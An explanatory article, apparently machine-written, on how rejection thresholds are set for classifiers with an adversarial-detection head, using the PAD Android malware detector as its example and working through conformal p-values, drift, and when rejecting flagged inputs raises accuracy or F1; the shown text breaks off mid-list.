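# Rejection thresholds for classifiers with an adversary-detection head, and when removing outliers fails to raise accuracy

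## Background: a classifier with a second output that flags suspicious inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, such as "spam" or "legitimate" to an email. An ordinary classifier returns a label for every input, including those unlike anything in its training data. A classifier with a reject option can instead withhold its prediction and leave the input to a person or to a slower, more thorough system. Researchers call this "rejection" or "abstention".

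Some security systems use a classifier with a second output, the detection head, which scores how likely it is that someone has tampered with each input. When the score passes a threshold, the system rejects the input and withholds its prediction. The main purpose is to protect against attackers, but designers usually also hope that the remaining predictions will be more accurate than the full set, and that accuracy will keep rising as the system rejects more inputs. In experiments, this happens only some of the time.

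### An Android malware detector with a detection head

The Android malware detector in *PAD* (Principled Adversarial Malware Detection; Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) is a good running example. It includes defences against disguised malware. Its classifier, f, is a neural network with two hidden layers of 200 units each. A feature extractor first turns each app into a string of 10,000 ones and zeros, where each 1 means that the app has a particular feature, such as requesting a certain permission or loading further code while running. From this string, f labels the app malicious or benign. Li and colleagues trained and tested the system on two collections of apps. The version of Drebin they used has 5,560 malicious and 42,333 benign apps, and Malscan has 11,583 malicious and 11,613 benign.

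An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the classifier get it wrong. In images, the pixel changes are typically too faint for a person to notice. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) point out in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that changes to malware must instead leave the app's malicious behaviour intact. Attackers therefore often add things, such as function calls inside code that never runs. They also want malware to pass as harmless and seldom want the reverse, so Li and colleagues craft their attacks from malicious apps only.

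The detection head, g, is meant to catch such apps. The term "head" covers more than one design. Grosse and colleagues added an extra class to the classifier's output and trained the model to put adversarial examples in it. Li and colleagues used a separate neural network that takes the same 10,000 features as f and outputs a detector score, g(x), for each app x. A higher score means a more suspicious app. They made noisy copies of ordinary apps by setting at least half of the features, chosen at random, to their maximum value, and trained g to distinguish the copies from the originals. In the full PAD system, f and g also undergo adversarial training, in which they learn from adversarial examples generated during training.

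The system flags an app when g(x) exceeds the threshold τ. Designers commonly set τ so that a chosen percentage of validation examples, held out of training, scores above it. That percentage is the rejection rate, and Li and colleagues write @5 for a rate of 5%. To succeed, an attack must make f output "benign" while keeping g(x) at or below τ. An attacker who ignores g makes an oblivious attack, and one who searches for a disguise that also keeps g(x) low makes an adaptive attack.

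When Li and colleagues write of rejecting "examples with high confidence from g", they mean apps with a high detector score. A high-confidence outlier is thus an input that g marks strongly as adversarial. The phrase does not describe the confidence of f, which may assign the same app a probability of 99.9% or of 51% for its label. Much of the theory of rejection uses the opposite convention. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, also write g for the score and τ for the threshold, but their g is a confidence score, so the system predicts when g is at or above τ and withholds when g is below it. Their results apply to a detection head only after a change of sign.

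### Two rules for a flagged app

Li and colleagues use two rules for apps that g flags. Under full rejection, the system withholds its prediction on every flagged app, whatever label f gave it. Under the one-sided rule, the system still reports a flagged app as malicious if f labels it malicious. If f labels it benign, the system outputs "not sure" and sends the app for further analysis.

| Detector score | Label from f | Full rejection | One-sided rule |
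|---|---|---|---|
| at or below τ | malicious | malicious | malicious |
| at or below τ | benign | benign | benign |
| above τ | malicious | withheld | malicious |
| above τ | benign | withheld | "not sure" |

The one-sided rule rejects a suspicious app only when f labels it clean, which is the dangerous case because the attacker wants malware to pass as clean. If f labels a tampered app malicious, the disguise has failed, and sending the app to an analyst as an open question gains nothing. Unlike full rejection, the one-sided rule can therefore never withhold a correct "malicious" verdict.

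Li and colleagues define their system's output using the one-sided rule. But in the experiment where they raised the rejection rate step by step on unattacked apps, they switched to full rejection to observe what g was doing. The puzzle about accuracy comes from that experiment. "Rejection" without qualification means full rejection.

### Accuracy and F1 on the apps that remain

Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system still gives a prediction. Selective accuracy is accuracy computed on those inputs alone:

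coverage = (inputs with g(x) ≤ τ) / (all inputs)

selective accuracy = (inputs with g(x) ≤ τ that f labels correctly) / (inputs with g(x) ≤ τ)

Rejection changes both the numerator and the denominator of selective accuracy. Selective accuracy rises when the classifier withholds a wrong prediction and falls when it withholds a correct one, unless all its predictions were correct.

Plain accuracy lumps together two kinds of success and two kinds of failure, which a confusion matrix keeps apart. Taking "malicious" as the positive class, a true positive (TP) is malware that f labels malicious and a false negative (FN) is malware that f labels benign. A false positive (FP) is a benign app that f labels malicious, and a true negative (TN) is a benign app that f labels benign. Li and colleagues report that an undefended version of f, with neither adversarial training nor a detection head, missed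 3.64% of the malware in the Drebin test set and raised a false alarm on 0.45% of the benign apps. They had put a fifth of the collection into that test set, so the counts must have been roughly these:

| | f outputs "malicious" | f outputs "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| App is malicious | 1,060 (TP) | 40 (FN) |
| App is benign | 38 (FP) | 8,430 (TN) |

Accuracy is (TP + TN) divided by the total, which gives 99.18%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because about 88.5% of the apps in the data are benign. A program that output "benign" for every app would therefore be about 88.5% accurate.

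For this reason malware researchers also report F1, which combines precision, the share of "malicious" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of malware that f catches. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and it simplifies to

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

With the counts above, F1 is 2,120 / 2,198, or 96.45%. The useless program gets an F1 of zero. True negatives do not appear in the formula, so the system could withhold its predictions on all 8,430 of them without changing F1, but every true positive it withholds lowers F1. Accuracy and F1 can therefore move in different directions when the system rejects a set of apps.

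### From Chow's rule to the detection head

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) traces the idea of letting a classifier decline to label an input to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970. Those papers cover the case where the probabilities are fully known. Chow's analysis centers on the posterior probability, which is the probability of a label given the input's features.

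Suppose a mistake incurs a loss of 1 and a rejection incurs a loss of c, where c is less than one half. Let p be the posterior probability that an app is malicious. If the system outputs the likelier label, its expected loss is the probability that the label is wrong, 1 − max(p, 1 − p). The system should therefore withhold a label when this probability is greater than c, which happens when p lies between c and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system outputs the positive label when p is above 0.8, the negative label when p is below 0.2, and no label in between.

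With more than two labels, the rule still rejects an input if its largest posterior probability is below a threshold T. As Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) explain in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, the largest posterior is the probability that the chosen label is correct, so the rule rejects the inputs most likely to be misclassified. Chow proved that no other rule gives a better trade-off between errors and rejections, but his proof requires exact posteriors, and a trained classifier only estimates them. Fumera and colleagues showed that the rule is no longer optimal when the errors in these estimates are large enough.

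El-Yaniv and Wiener gave the field much of its present vocabulary. They adopted the name "selective classification" and described a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), where g decides whether to accept the input. They studied the trade-off between coverage and risk, which is the average loss on accepted inputs. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, risk equals one minus selective accuracy. They wrote that most earlier mechanisms followed the maxim "when confused or when in doubt, refuse to classify".

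Their main result concerns an idealised setting in which some classifier among the candidates is perfect. If the list of candidates is finite, the system can reject every input on which the candidates that fit the training data disagree. It will then make no mistakes on the rest, and the guaranteed coverage approaches 100% as the training set grows. They noted that the usual practice of putting a threshold on a classifier's soft scores does not produce this optimal rule. Like Chow's rule, though, the optimal rule chooses which inputs to reject based on where the classifier could be wrong.

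The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) divides rejection into two types. Ambiguity rejection, which includes Chow's rule, covers regions where the classifier cannot recover the right relation between features and labels, for instance because the classes overlap. A detection head is meant for the second type, novelty rejection (also called outlier rejection), which covers inputs too unlike the training data. The survey lists adversarial examples as one source of such inputs.

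In PAD, g takes the app as input but not f's output for it. The survey by Hendrickx and colleagues calls this kind of g a separated rejector. It filters inputs before they reach the classifier, so a designer can add it to any existing f. The drawback, according to the survey, is that the rejector cannot always make use of the classifier's mistakes.

### Why removing outliers ought to help

It is reasonable to expect that removing outliers will raise accuracy, partly by analogy with Chow's logic. If the system always removes the inputs it is least likely to classify correctly, accuracy on the rest can only rise or stay level. Outliers may be such inputs because, as Hendrickx and colleagues explain, many models do badly when they have to extrapolate to regions with little or no training data, so an unfamiliar input is more likely to be misclassified.

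Grosse and colleagues argued that adversarial examples must come from outside the distribution the classifier learned, because otherwise it would classify them correctly. A detector should therefore be able to pick them out. They reasoned that training a model to recognise inputs from outside the distribution removes at least part of its error. On two of their three datasets, the extra class caught more than 80% of the adversarial examples, although they acknowledged later work that broke the defence with stronger attacks.

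In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) state the strict form of the expectation, that performance on the remaining inputs should never fall as a system rejects inputs from least to most trustworthy. They compared sixteen ways of scoring Android apps over thirty months of data, which included ordinary changes in the apps but no staged attacks. For nine of them, rejection lowered F1 on the accepted apps.

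The undefended Drebin classifier made about 78 mistakes on roughly 9,570 apps. A score that ranked all of these mistakes highest would raise selective accuracy and F1 to 100% at a rejection rate of 1%, though some correct predictions would also be rejected. A detection head does not have such a ranking. An unattacked test set also contains no adversarial examples to remove, so Grosse and colleagues' argument does not apply. The flagged apps are then ordinary apps that happen to score high, and whether f misclassifies them more often than the others depends on the particular f and g.

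Li and colleagues expected accuracy or F1 on unattacked malware data to rise as they increased the rejection rate from 1% to 5% and then 10%. But with some detection heads the scores barely changed, and with PAD's own head, F1 on Drebin fell.

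## Setting the threshold from validation data

A short calculation on validation examples converts a rejection rate such as @5 into a threshold. These examples must not have been used to train f or g. A detection head tends to give lower scores to ordinary inputs it was trained on, so a threshold calculated from training examples would be too low and reject too many new inputs.

### From a percentage to a threshold

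With 1,000 validation examples and a target of @5, the designer runs g on every example, sorts the detector scores from lowest to highest, and sets τ equal to the 950th. Fifty examples then score above τ, if no scores tie at the cut. After that, τ stays fixed. The system does not rank new inputs against one another, so it might reject none of the next hundred inputs, or thirty of them.

τ is the 0.95 quantile of the validation scores. The calculation uses no labels and no information about which examples are attacks. The designer chooses the 5%, and that share of the validation set falls above τ however many outliers the set contains. If all 1,000 examples are ordinary apps, @5 rejects 50 of them. If 200 are attacks with the highest scores, @5 rejects 50 of those and lets the other 150 through.

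On clean data, meaning data without attacks, the rejected inputs are the normal inputs with the highest scores. Li and colleagues suggest that one reason accuracy hardly changed with two of their detection heads is that the rejected examples came from the same distribution as the rest, so f did about as well on them.

On the Drebin test set, @5 rejects roughly 478 apps. Even if these included all of the 78 or so apps that the undefended classifier gets wrong, the other 400 or so would be apps it classifies correctly.

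### What the percentage refers to

Published systems differ in the percentage they choose and what it is a percentage of. In their experiments with attacks, Li and colleagues rejected the top-scoring 5% of validation examples, following a convention from three earlier papers on detection.

In *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019) set the threshold to reject 10% of unattacked images, twice the rate above. Their system combines the internal signals from three layers of an image-recognition network into one score per class. It rejects an image if the highest class score does not exceed the threshold, so here a low score is suspicious.

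Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023) also use a figure of 10% in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, but with a different meaning. Their classifier makes 100 slightly randomised predictions for each image and rejects the image if too few agree. They chose the cut-off so that at most 10% of clean images are both correctly classified and rejected. Rejected images that were misclassified do not count towards this 10%, so the total rejection rate can be much higher.

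In their results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier labelled 77.68% of clean images correctly without rejection. With rejection, it was right on 89.63% of the images it accepted. If the rejections used up the whole allowance, 67.68% of all images were both accepted and correct, so the system accepted 67.68 / 89.63, or about 75.5%, of all images and rejected nearly a quarter. The same calculation for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, gives a rejection rate of about one half.

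The rule is meant to make each classifier in a comparison give up the same number of correct predictions, however accurate it is. For the same reason, Addepalli and colleagues set the threshold on the test set itself, though they note that a held-out validation set would do in practice. A deployed system's threshold can't be set on the data it will encounter, so its actual rejection rate will differ somewhat from the target. An earlier method, CCAT (confidence-calibrated adversarial training), used the same kind of allowance but set it at 1%.

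One can also fit a curve to the tail instead of reading off a raw quantile. Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025) do this in *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. They measure how far each training example lies from its neighbours of the same class inside the network, then fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the distances above a preset value. The threshold is the distance that has a chosen small probability of being exceeded under the fitted distribution. This allows a target rate such as 0.01%, for which a sample of 1,000 raw scores would probably contain no example beyond the threshold. However, the accuracy of the threshold depends on how well the distribution fits the tail.

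### Sampling error and the conformal p-value

The 950th of 1,000 validation scores is an estimate, and another 1,000 examples would give a different τ. If a new clean input comes from the same distribution as the validation examples and no scores are tied, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,001 gaps around and between the sorted validation scores. Fifty-one of these gaps lie above the 950th score, so the chance of rejection is 51/1,001, or 5.09%. With 100 examples and τ at the 95th score, the chance is 6/101, or 5.9%. The plain quantile rule therefore rejects slightly more clean inputs than the intended 5%.

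A small correction removes this excess. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, treat detection as a statistical test of whether a new input comes from the same distribution as the validation set. With n validation examples x₁, …, xₙ, and high scores as the suspicious ones, the conformal p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of validation examples with g(xᵢ) ≥ g(x)) / (n + 1).

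If 19 of 1,000 validation examples score at least as high as x, then p(x) = 20/1,001, or about 2%. The system rejects x when p(x) is at most the target rate α. For α = 5% and n = 1,000, this is equivalent to moving τ from the 950th score to the 951st, which lowers the chance of rejecting a clean input to 50/1,001, just under 5%.

A clean input has a p-value of α or less with probability at most α. This guarantee holds for any g, any distribution of inputs and any number of validation examples, provided that the validation examples and the new input are exchangeable. Exchangeable means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, which is true of independent draws from one distribution. With n validation examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a test at 1% needs at least 99 of them to reject anything.

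The guarantee covers only the rejection rate on clean inputs. A head that returned random numbers would satisfy it. At @5, such a head would reject 5% of clean inputs and 5% of attacks, leaving the expected accuracy on the remaining inputs unchanged.

The guarantee is also an average over all the validation sets that the designer might have collected. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) illustrate this with two draws of the validation set in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. If the scores in a validation set are unusually low, the p-values of all later inputs will be too small. A company with such a set will therefore reject too many clean inputs until it replaces the set.

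Bates and colleagues use an exact result for the size of this error. Let ℓ be (n + 1)α rounded down. For continuous scores, the true rate at which a given conformal threshold rejects clean inputs follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution across validation sets. Its standard deviation, in percentage points, is as follows:

| Validation examples | Target 1% | Target 5% | Target 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
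| 100 | 0.98 | 2.15 | 2.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The error relative to the target is roughly 1/√(nα), so it depends on how many validation examples lie above the threshold. With 50 examples above it, the true rate typically differs from the target by about 14% of the target, and with 10, by about 32%. Strict thresholds therefore need large validation sets. Bates and colleagues note that with 1,600 examples, a true rate above 12% is very unlikely for a 10% target, but a true rate above 1.5% is quite possible for a 1% target.

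They also construct a stricter p-value for designers who have only one validation set. It is valid for that set at every threshold simultaneously, with a confidence level the designer picks. For 1,000 examples and 90% confidence, the adjustment raises an ordinary p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. These larger p-values can make the test miss more real outliers.

Splitting the data into training and validation parts adds another source of random variation. Bashari, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Derandomized novelty detection with FDR control via conformal e-values*, show that two analyses of the same data can flag different inputs only because the random split was different. They address this by repeating the analysis over several splits and combining the evidence for each input.

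### Outliers in the validation set

More validation data reduces sampling error, but it does not correct errors caused by using the wrong kind of data. For example, the validation set may already contain attacks that nobody has noticed.

Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 examples are attacks and that they have the 30 highest scores. At @5, 50 examples lie above τ, but only 20 of them are clean. The threshold therefore rejects 20 of the 970 clean examples, or 2.1%, instead of the intended 5%. It is too high, so more attacks will score below it in use.

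Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a general version. With n₀ clean examples and n₁ outliers in the validation set, the rate of rejecting clean inputs is at most

α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F),

where F is the expected share of those outliers that score at or below the threshold. With F = 0 and the numbers above, the bound is 2.1%. The effect reverses when F exceeds 1 − α, which happens if the outliers tend to score lower than clean inputs. An adaptive attacker tries to keep g(x) low, so this case is a real possibility. Its effect on τ is slight, however. Even with F = 1, the bound in this example rises only from 5% to about 5.2%.

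In experiments with six image collections, outliers in the validation data made the test reject too few images. The target was to reject 1% of clean images, but when 5% of the validation images were outliers, the test rejected only 0.4%. A test that used a fully clean validation set caught 1.96 times as many outliers.

Deleting the highest-scoring validation examples to remove outliers before setting τ pushes τ down too far, because some clean examples also have high scores. When Bashari, Sesia and Romano deleted the top 5%, the test rejected 3.6% of clean images, more than three times the target. Their method, Label-Trim, has a person inspect the 50 highest-scoring examples and deletes only the outliers. It rejected 0.8% of clean images and caught 1.79 times as many outliers as the test without cleaning. When the 50 inspections were instead used on randomly chosen examples to build a small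 clean set, the test caught no outliers, because a set of 50 cannot produce a p-value as low as 1%.

### A different class mix, and drift

The mix of classes can also differ between validation and use. Suppose that 10% of the validation apps are malware, and that τ flags 32% of the malware and 2% of the benign apps. The overall rejection rate is 0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2% = 5%, as intended. If g and the apps within each class stay the same but half of the apps are malware, as in the Malscan collection, the same τ rejects 17%. If only 1% are malware, it rejects 2.3%. Setting a threshold for each class separately would at least keep the rejection rate within each class fixed.

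*Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) calls this change label shift and distinguishes it from covariate shift and concept drift. In covariate shift, certain features become more or less common. In concept drift, the relation between features and labels changes, for instance when a new malware family appears whose features look just like those of benign apps. Security researchers commonly use "concept drift" for all three, since it is hard to tell how much each contributes to the errors. Any of them can break exchangeability, because new apps then no longer come from the same distribution as the validation apps.

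A very small change to the images can cause a classifier to reject most of them. Addepalli and colleagues added random noise of 1/255, a single step of pixel brightness, to CIFAR-10 images. CCAT rejected 78.6% of the noisy images, although a network with standard training still classified 92.4% of them correctly.

Malware changes over time, so Barbero and colleagues trained a detector on Android apps from 2014, set rejection thresholds using data from the same year, and tested it month by month on apps from 2015 to 2018. Their system, Transcendent, compares each new app with earlier apps of the class the classifier assigned to it, and rejects the prediction if the app fits that class badly. Unlike the quantile rule, their procedure for setting thresholds uses labels. It searches for the thresholds that give the highest F1 on accepted apps while rejecting less than 15% of apps.

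The rejection rate started near the calibrated level and then rose each year. Barbero and colleagues expected about 20 rejections a day and got an average of 26.45. This was still manageable, given an earlier estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day.

Transcendent's extra rejections were mostly useful. Without rejection, the classifier became worse than random guessing in under a year. With it, two of the three versions of Transcendent kept F1 on accepted apps above 0.8 for two years. For those two versions, F1 on the rejected apps was zero in every month, so the classifier would have missed all of the rejected malware. A rising rejection rate can thus be a sign that a classifier is going out of date, but only if the score tracks the classifier's mistakes. Unlike PAD's g, Transcendent's score takes the predicted class into account.

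An operator can try to keep the rejection rate steady by recalculating τ regularly. Herzog and colleagues tested this on Android apps from July 2022 to December 2024. At the start of each month, they chose the threshold that would have rejected an average of 400 apps per month over the previous six months. This target was 11.7% of arriving apps on average. The six-month window came closer to the target than a fixed threshold or one based on all earlier months.

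The rejection rate still missed its target, and its average ranged from 8.9% to 23.6% across the sixteen scores. Thirteen scores rejected too few apps, and for twelve of these the shortfall grew over time. Rates differed even between scores that used the same classifier, CADE. A score based on distance from the class centres rejected 12.7% of apps, and one based on the classifier's own confidence rejected 23.6%.

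That threshold was also erratic, which the 23.6% average doesn't show. Herzog and colleagues ran each score over 30 months with five random starting points, giving 150 monthly results. In 31 of them, the confidence-based threshold accepted fewer than 20 apps, although at least about 1,700 arrived each month. Those 31 results account for most of the average, and the rejection rate in the other 119 works out at under 4%.

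### How many rejected inputs are attacks

Even when a threshold meets its target exactly, very few of the rejected inputs can be attacks. Suppose that 0.1% of inputs are attacks, and that the system rejects 90% of attacks and 5% of clean inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it would reject 90 of the 100 attacks and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean inputs. Attacks would make up about 1.8% of the 5,085 rejections, and an analyst would go through about 55 false alarms for each attack.

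In general, if a share π of inputs are attacks, the system rejects a share d of attacks and a share φ of clean inputs, then

share of rejections that are attacks = πd / (πd + (1 − π)φ).

When attacks are rare, they make up a sizeable part of the rejections only if φ is about as small as π. In this example, half of the rejections would be attacks if φ fell to about 0.09% while the system still caught 90% of attacks. Such a threshold would be hard to set because a conformal test at 0.09% needs more than 1,100 clean validation examples to reject anything, and about 55,000 to have 50 examples above the threshold.

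An operator could not detect the attacks from the total number of rejections either. In the 2023 paper on random splits, Bashari and colleagues describe a way to estimate, without labels, the share of rejections that are false alarms. They use the share of validation examples above the threshold as the expected share of new inputs that are false alarms, and divide it by the share of new inputs that the system rejects. Here that is 5% divided by 5.085%, or about 98%. But with 1,000 validation examples, the standard deviation of the true rejection rate is 0.69 percentage points, or about 690 inputs in 100,000, so an excess of 85 rejections would be too small to detect.

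Accuracy also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose now that 10% of inputs are attacks, that the system rejects 80% of attacks and 5% of clean inputs, and that f is 99% accurate on clean inputs and 20% accurate on attacked ones. Suppose also that, within each group, rejection is unrelated to whether f is right. For 100,000 inputs, the counts are these:

| | Clean | Attacked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
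| All inputs | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Of these, f is right on | 89,100 | 2,000 | 91,100 |
| Inputs that the system accepts | 85,500 | 2,000 | 87,500 |
| Of these, f is right on | 84,645 | 400 | 85,045 |

Accuracy rises from 91.1% on all inputs to 85,045 / 87,500, or 97.2%, on the accepted ones. (This is selective accuracy, which doesn't count rejected attacks as successes.) It rises only because attacks make up 10% of all inputs but 2.3% of the accepted ones. The classifier is still right on 99% of clean inputs and 20% of attacked ones, so each one-percentage-point drop in the attack share adds 0.79 points of accuracy (the 79-point difference divided by 100).

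If attacks are rarer and the other rates stay the same, there is less to gain:

| Attacks among inputs | Accuracy on all inputs | Accuracy on accepted inputs | Attacks among rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.10% | 97.19% | 64% |
| 1% | 98.21% | 98.83% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 98.92% | 98.98% | 1.6% |
| none | 99.00% | 99.00% | none |

The last row, like Li and colleagues' experiment on unattacked apps, contains no attacks, and the system withholds 5% of its predictions without gaining accuracy.

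## When removing flagged inputs raises accuracy and F1

Rejection withholds some of f's labels but doesn't change any, so the number of errors among the remaining inputs can only fall or stay the same. If accuracy or F1 falls, it is because the system withheld correct predictions.

### The condition for accuracy

Let N be the number of inputs and E the number that f gets wrong. Suppose the system rejects r inputs, of which e are errors. The error rate is E/N before rejection and (E − e)/(N − r) after it, so accuracy rises when

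(E − e)/(N − r) < E/N.

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves Ne > Er, which is the same as

e/E > r/N.

Accuracy rises if and only if the system rejects a larger share of the classifier f's errors than of all inputs. Equivalently, f must be wrong more often on the rejected inputs than on the full set (e/r > E/N, where f misclassifies e of the r rejected inputs and E of all N inputs). If the two error rates are equal, accuracy stays the same. If f makes no errors, accuracy is 100% whatever the system rejects.

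When a classifier is accurate, rejecting inputs can raise its accuracy even if few of them were misclassified. The undefended Drebin classifier has an error rate of about 0.8%, so four errors among the roughly 478 apps rejected at @5 would be enough to raise accuracy.

The size of the change follows from the same quantities:

new error rate = old error rate × (1 − e/E) / (1 − r/N).

On the Drebin data, a head that removes 5% of the apps and 10% of the errors lowers the error rate from 0.82% to 0.77%. A head that removes 5% of the apps but none of the errors raises it to 0.86%. Accuracy moves by about 0.04 percentage points in either case, so a plot of accuracy against the rejection rate can look flat for both a mildly useful head and a useless one.

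### The condition for F1

F1 gives both kinds of error the same weight, so FP + FN in its formula is simply E. If T is the number of true positives,

F1 = 2T / (2T + E) = 1 / (1 + E/(2T)).

F1 thus depends only on the ratio of errors to true positives. If the system removes e errors and t true positives, F1 rises when (E − e)/(T − t) is less than E/T, and this simplifies as before to

e/E > t/T.

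Removing flagged inputs raises F1 if and only if it removes a larger share of the errors than of the true positives, provided that at least one true positive remains. Removing true negatives does not change F1.

Removing flagged inputs raises accuracy but lowers F1 when the head flags a larger share of errors than of all inputs, and an even larger share of true positives. Li and colleagues saw F1 fall on Drebin, so their head removed a larger share of the true positives than of the errors.

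### A worked example

In this example, f classifies 1,000 inputs, producing 90 true positives, 10 false negatives, 20 false positives and 880 true negatives. It makes 30 errors, so its accuracy is 97.0%, and its F1 is 180/210, or 85.7%. In each case below, the system rejects 100 inputs, or 10%.

| | Errors removed | True positives removed | True negatives removed | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
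| No rejection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97.0% | 85.7% |
| Case A | 20 of 30 (67%) | 10 of 90 (11%) | 70 | 98.9% | 94.1% |
| Case B | 6 of 30 (20%) | 60 of 90 (67%) | 34 | 97.3% | 71.4% |
| Case C | 2 of 30 (7%) | 0 of 90 (0%) | 98 | 96.9% | 86.5% |

In Case A the head flags two thirds of the errors, and both measures rise. In Case B it flags 20% of the errors, twice as many as random rejection would, so accuracy improves slightly. But it also removes two thirds of the true positives, and F1 drops by 14 points. In Case C the head flags fewer errors than random rejection would, which lowers accuracy, yet F1 rises because almost everything it removes is a true negative. Both measures would fall if the system removed 2 errors, 20 true positives and 78 true negatives, with accuracy dropping to 96.9% and F1 to 83.3%.

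A bad detection head can lower F1 much more than accuracy. No matter which 100 of these inputs the system rejects, accuracy stays at or above 96.7%, which is its value when none of the rejected inputs are errors. F1 can fall to zero, because 100 rejections are enough to remove all 90 true positives.

### The one-sided rule protects F1 but not accuracy

The one-sided rule withholds only "benign" labels, which are either false negatives or true negatives. This makes t zero, so F1 on the remaining inputs cannot fall. If f has at least one true positive, F1 rises when the system withholds any false negative. Precision stays the same because the rule withholds no true or false positives, so the whole gain comes from recall.

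Unlike F1, accuracy can fall under the one-sided rule. It falls in Case C, which could arise under this rule if both of the removed errors were false negatives. In the extreme case, if g flags every input, the system withholds all 890 "benign" labels and keeps 90 true positives and 20 false positives. F1 rises from 85.7% to 90.0%, while accuracy falls from 97.0% to 81.8%.

A higher F1 under this rule is therefore weak evidence that g works. Even a head that returned random numbers would raise F1 on average, because it would withhold some false negatives and no true positives. Comparing the share of false negatives withheld with the share of all "benign" labels withheld is more informative, because a random head would make these shares equal on average.

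### Measures with a higher or different bar

Selective accuracy ignores the loss from withholding a correct prediction. In Chow's setting, a mistake has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. Rejecting r inputs, e of which were misclassified, changes the total loss from E to E − e + cr. This lowers the total only if e/r, the error rate among the rejected inputs, is greater than c. That rate is 20% in Case A, 6% in Case B and 2% in Case C, so c must be below 0.2, 0.06 and 0.02 respectively.

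*Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) supplements accuracy on the non-rejected inputs with a measure called classification quality. *Robust hyperspectral image classification with rejection fields* (2015) defines it as the share of all inputs that are either correct and kept or wrong and rejected. Rejecting an error adds one to the count of such inputs and rejecting a correct prediction subtracts one, so quality improves only if more than half of the rejected inputs are errors. In the worked example, rejection does more harm than good by this measure, even in Case A. Quality is 97.0% without rejection and 91.0%, 88.2% and 87.4% in Cases A, B and C.

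Some evaluations use AUC, the probability that f gives a randomly chosen malicious app a higher maliciousness score than a randomly chosen benign one. This equals the average, over all malicious apps, of the share of benign apps that each one outranks. Removing a malicious app therefore raises AUC when its share is below that average. Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, prove a sufficient condition based only on the app's rank, counted from the lowest score. Removal raises AUC if this rank, divided by the number of apps, is at most AUC times the share of benign apps. With an AUC of 0.9 and 90% benign apps, the condition covers any malicious app in the lowest 81% of the ranking, whether or not f labels it correctly.

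### From one threshold to a whole curve

Raising the rejection rate from 5% to 10% removes another slice of inputs, those with detector scores between the two thresholds. This raises accuracy if f is wrong more often on the slice than on all the inputs accepted at 5%. Accuracy can therefore rise up to 5% rejection and fall afterwards if the errors are concentrated among the inputs with the highest detector scores.

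Accuracy on the remaining inputs never falls as more high-scoring inputs are removed if f's error rate never decreases as the detector score increases. Each slice removed then has an error rate at least as high as that of the inputs left. *Odds Law* (2026) proves this for a score equal to the true log-odds that an answer is correct, but only the order of the scores matters, so they need not be accurate as probabilities. Accuracy can also rise at every step when the order is imperfect. For example, if three equal slices have error rates of 1%, 5% and 4%, from the lowest detector scores to the highest, removing the top slice lowers the overall error rate from 3.3% to 3%, and removing the next lowers it to 1%.

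Rejecting inputs can raise accuracy but lower F1, even when the system's probabilities are exact. Suppose f outputs "malicious" for 100 apps, each with a 70% chance of being malware, and "benign" for 900 apps, each with a 5% chance. On average, this gives 70 true positives, 30 false positives, 45 false negatives and 855 true negatives, so accuracy is 92.5% and F1 is 65.1%. Chow's rule rejects the least certain apps first, which here are the 100 labeled "malicious". Accuracy rises to 95.0%, the best possible at that coverage, but F1 drops to zero because no true positives remain.

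### The upper bound for a perfect ordering

For accuracy, Rabanser and Papernot compare each selective classifier with an ideal one that rejects all of its errors before any of its correct predictions. If f has accuracy a without rejection, the ideal selective accuracy at coverage c is

- 1, if c ≤ a
- a/c, if c > a.

If coverage is at most a, there are enough correct predictions to fill the accepted set. At higher coverage, the accepted set must include some errors, even if the system accepts every correct prediction. With a = 97%, the bound is 98.0% at a rejection rate of 1%, 99.0% at 2%, and 100% at 3% or more.

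The selective classification gap is the difference between this bound and the actual selective accuracy. At 90% coverage it is 1.1 points in Case A, 2.7 in Case B and 3.1 in Case C. Random rejection would leave accuracy at 97.0% on average, a gap of 3.0 points, so the head in Case C does slightly worse than chance.

No real system is likely to reach the bound, because it assumes that the score can identify each individual error. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the shortfall to five sources:

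- Bayes noise is the uncertainty that remains when all the features are known. If a malicious app and a benign one have identical features, any classifier gets one of them wrong, and no score can tell which.
- Approximation error comes from f being worse than the best possible classifier for the data.
- Ranking error is the accuracy lost because the score does not order inputs by their chance of being misclassified.
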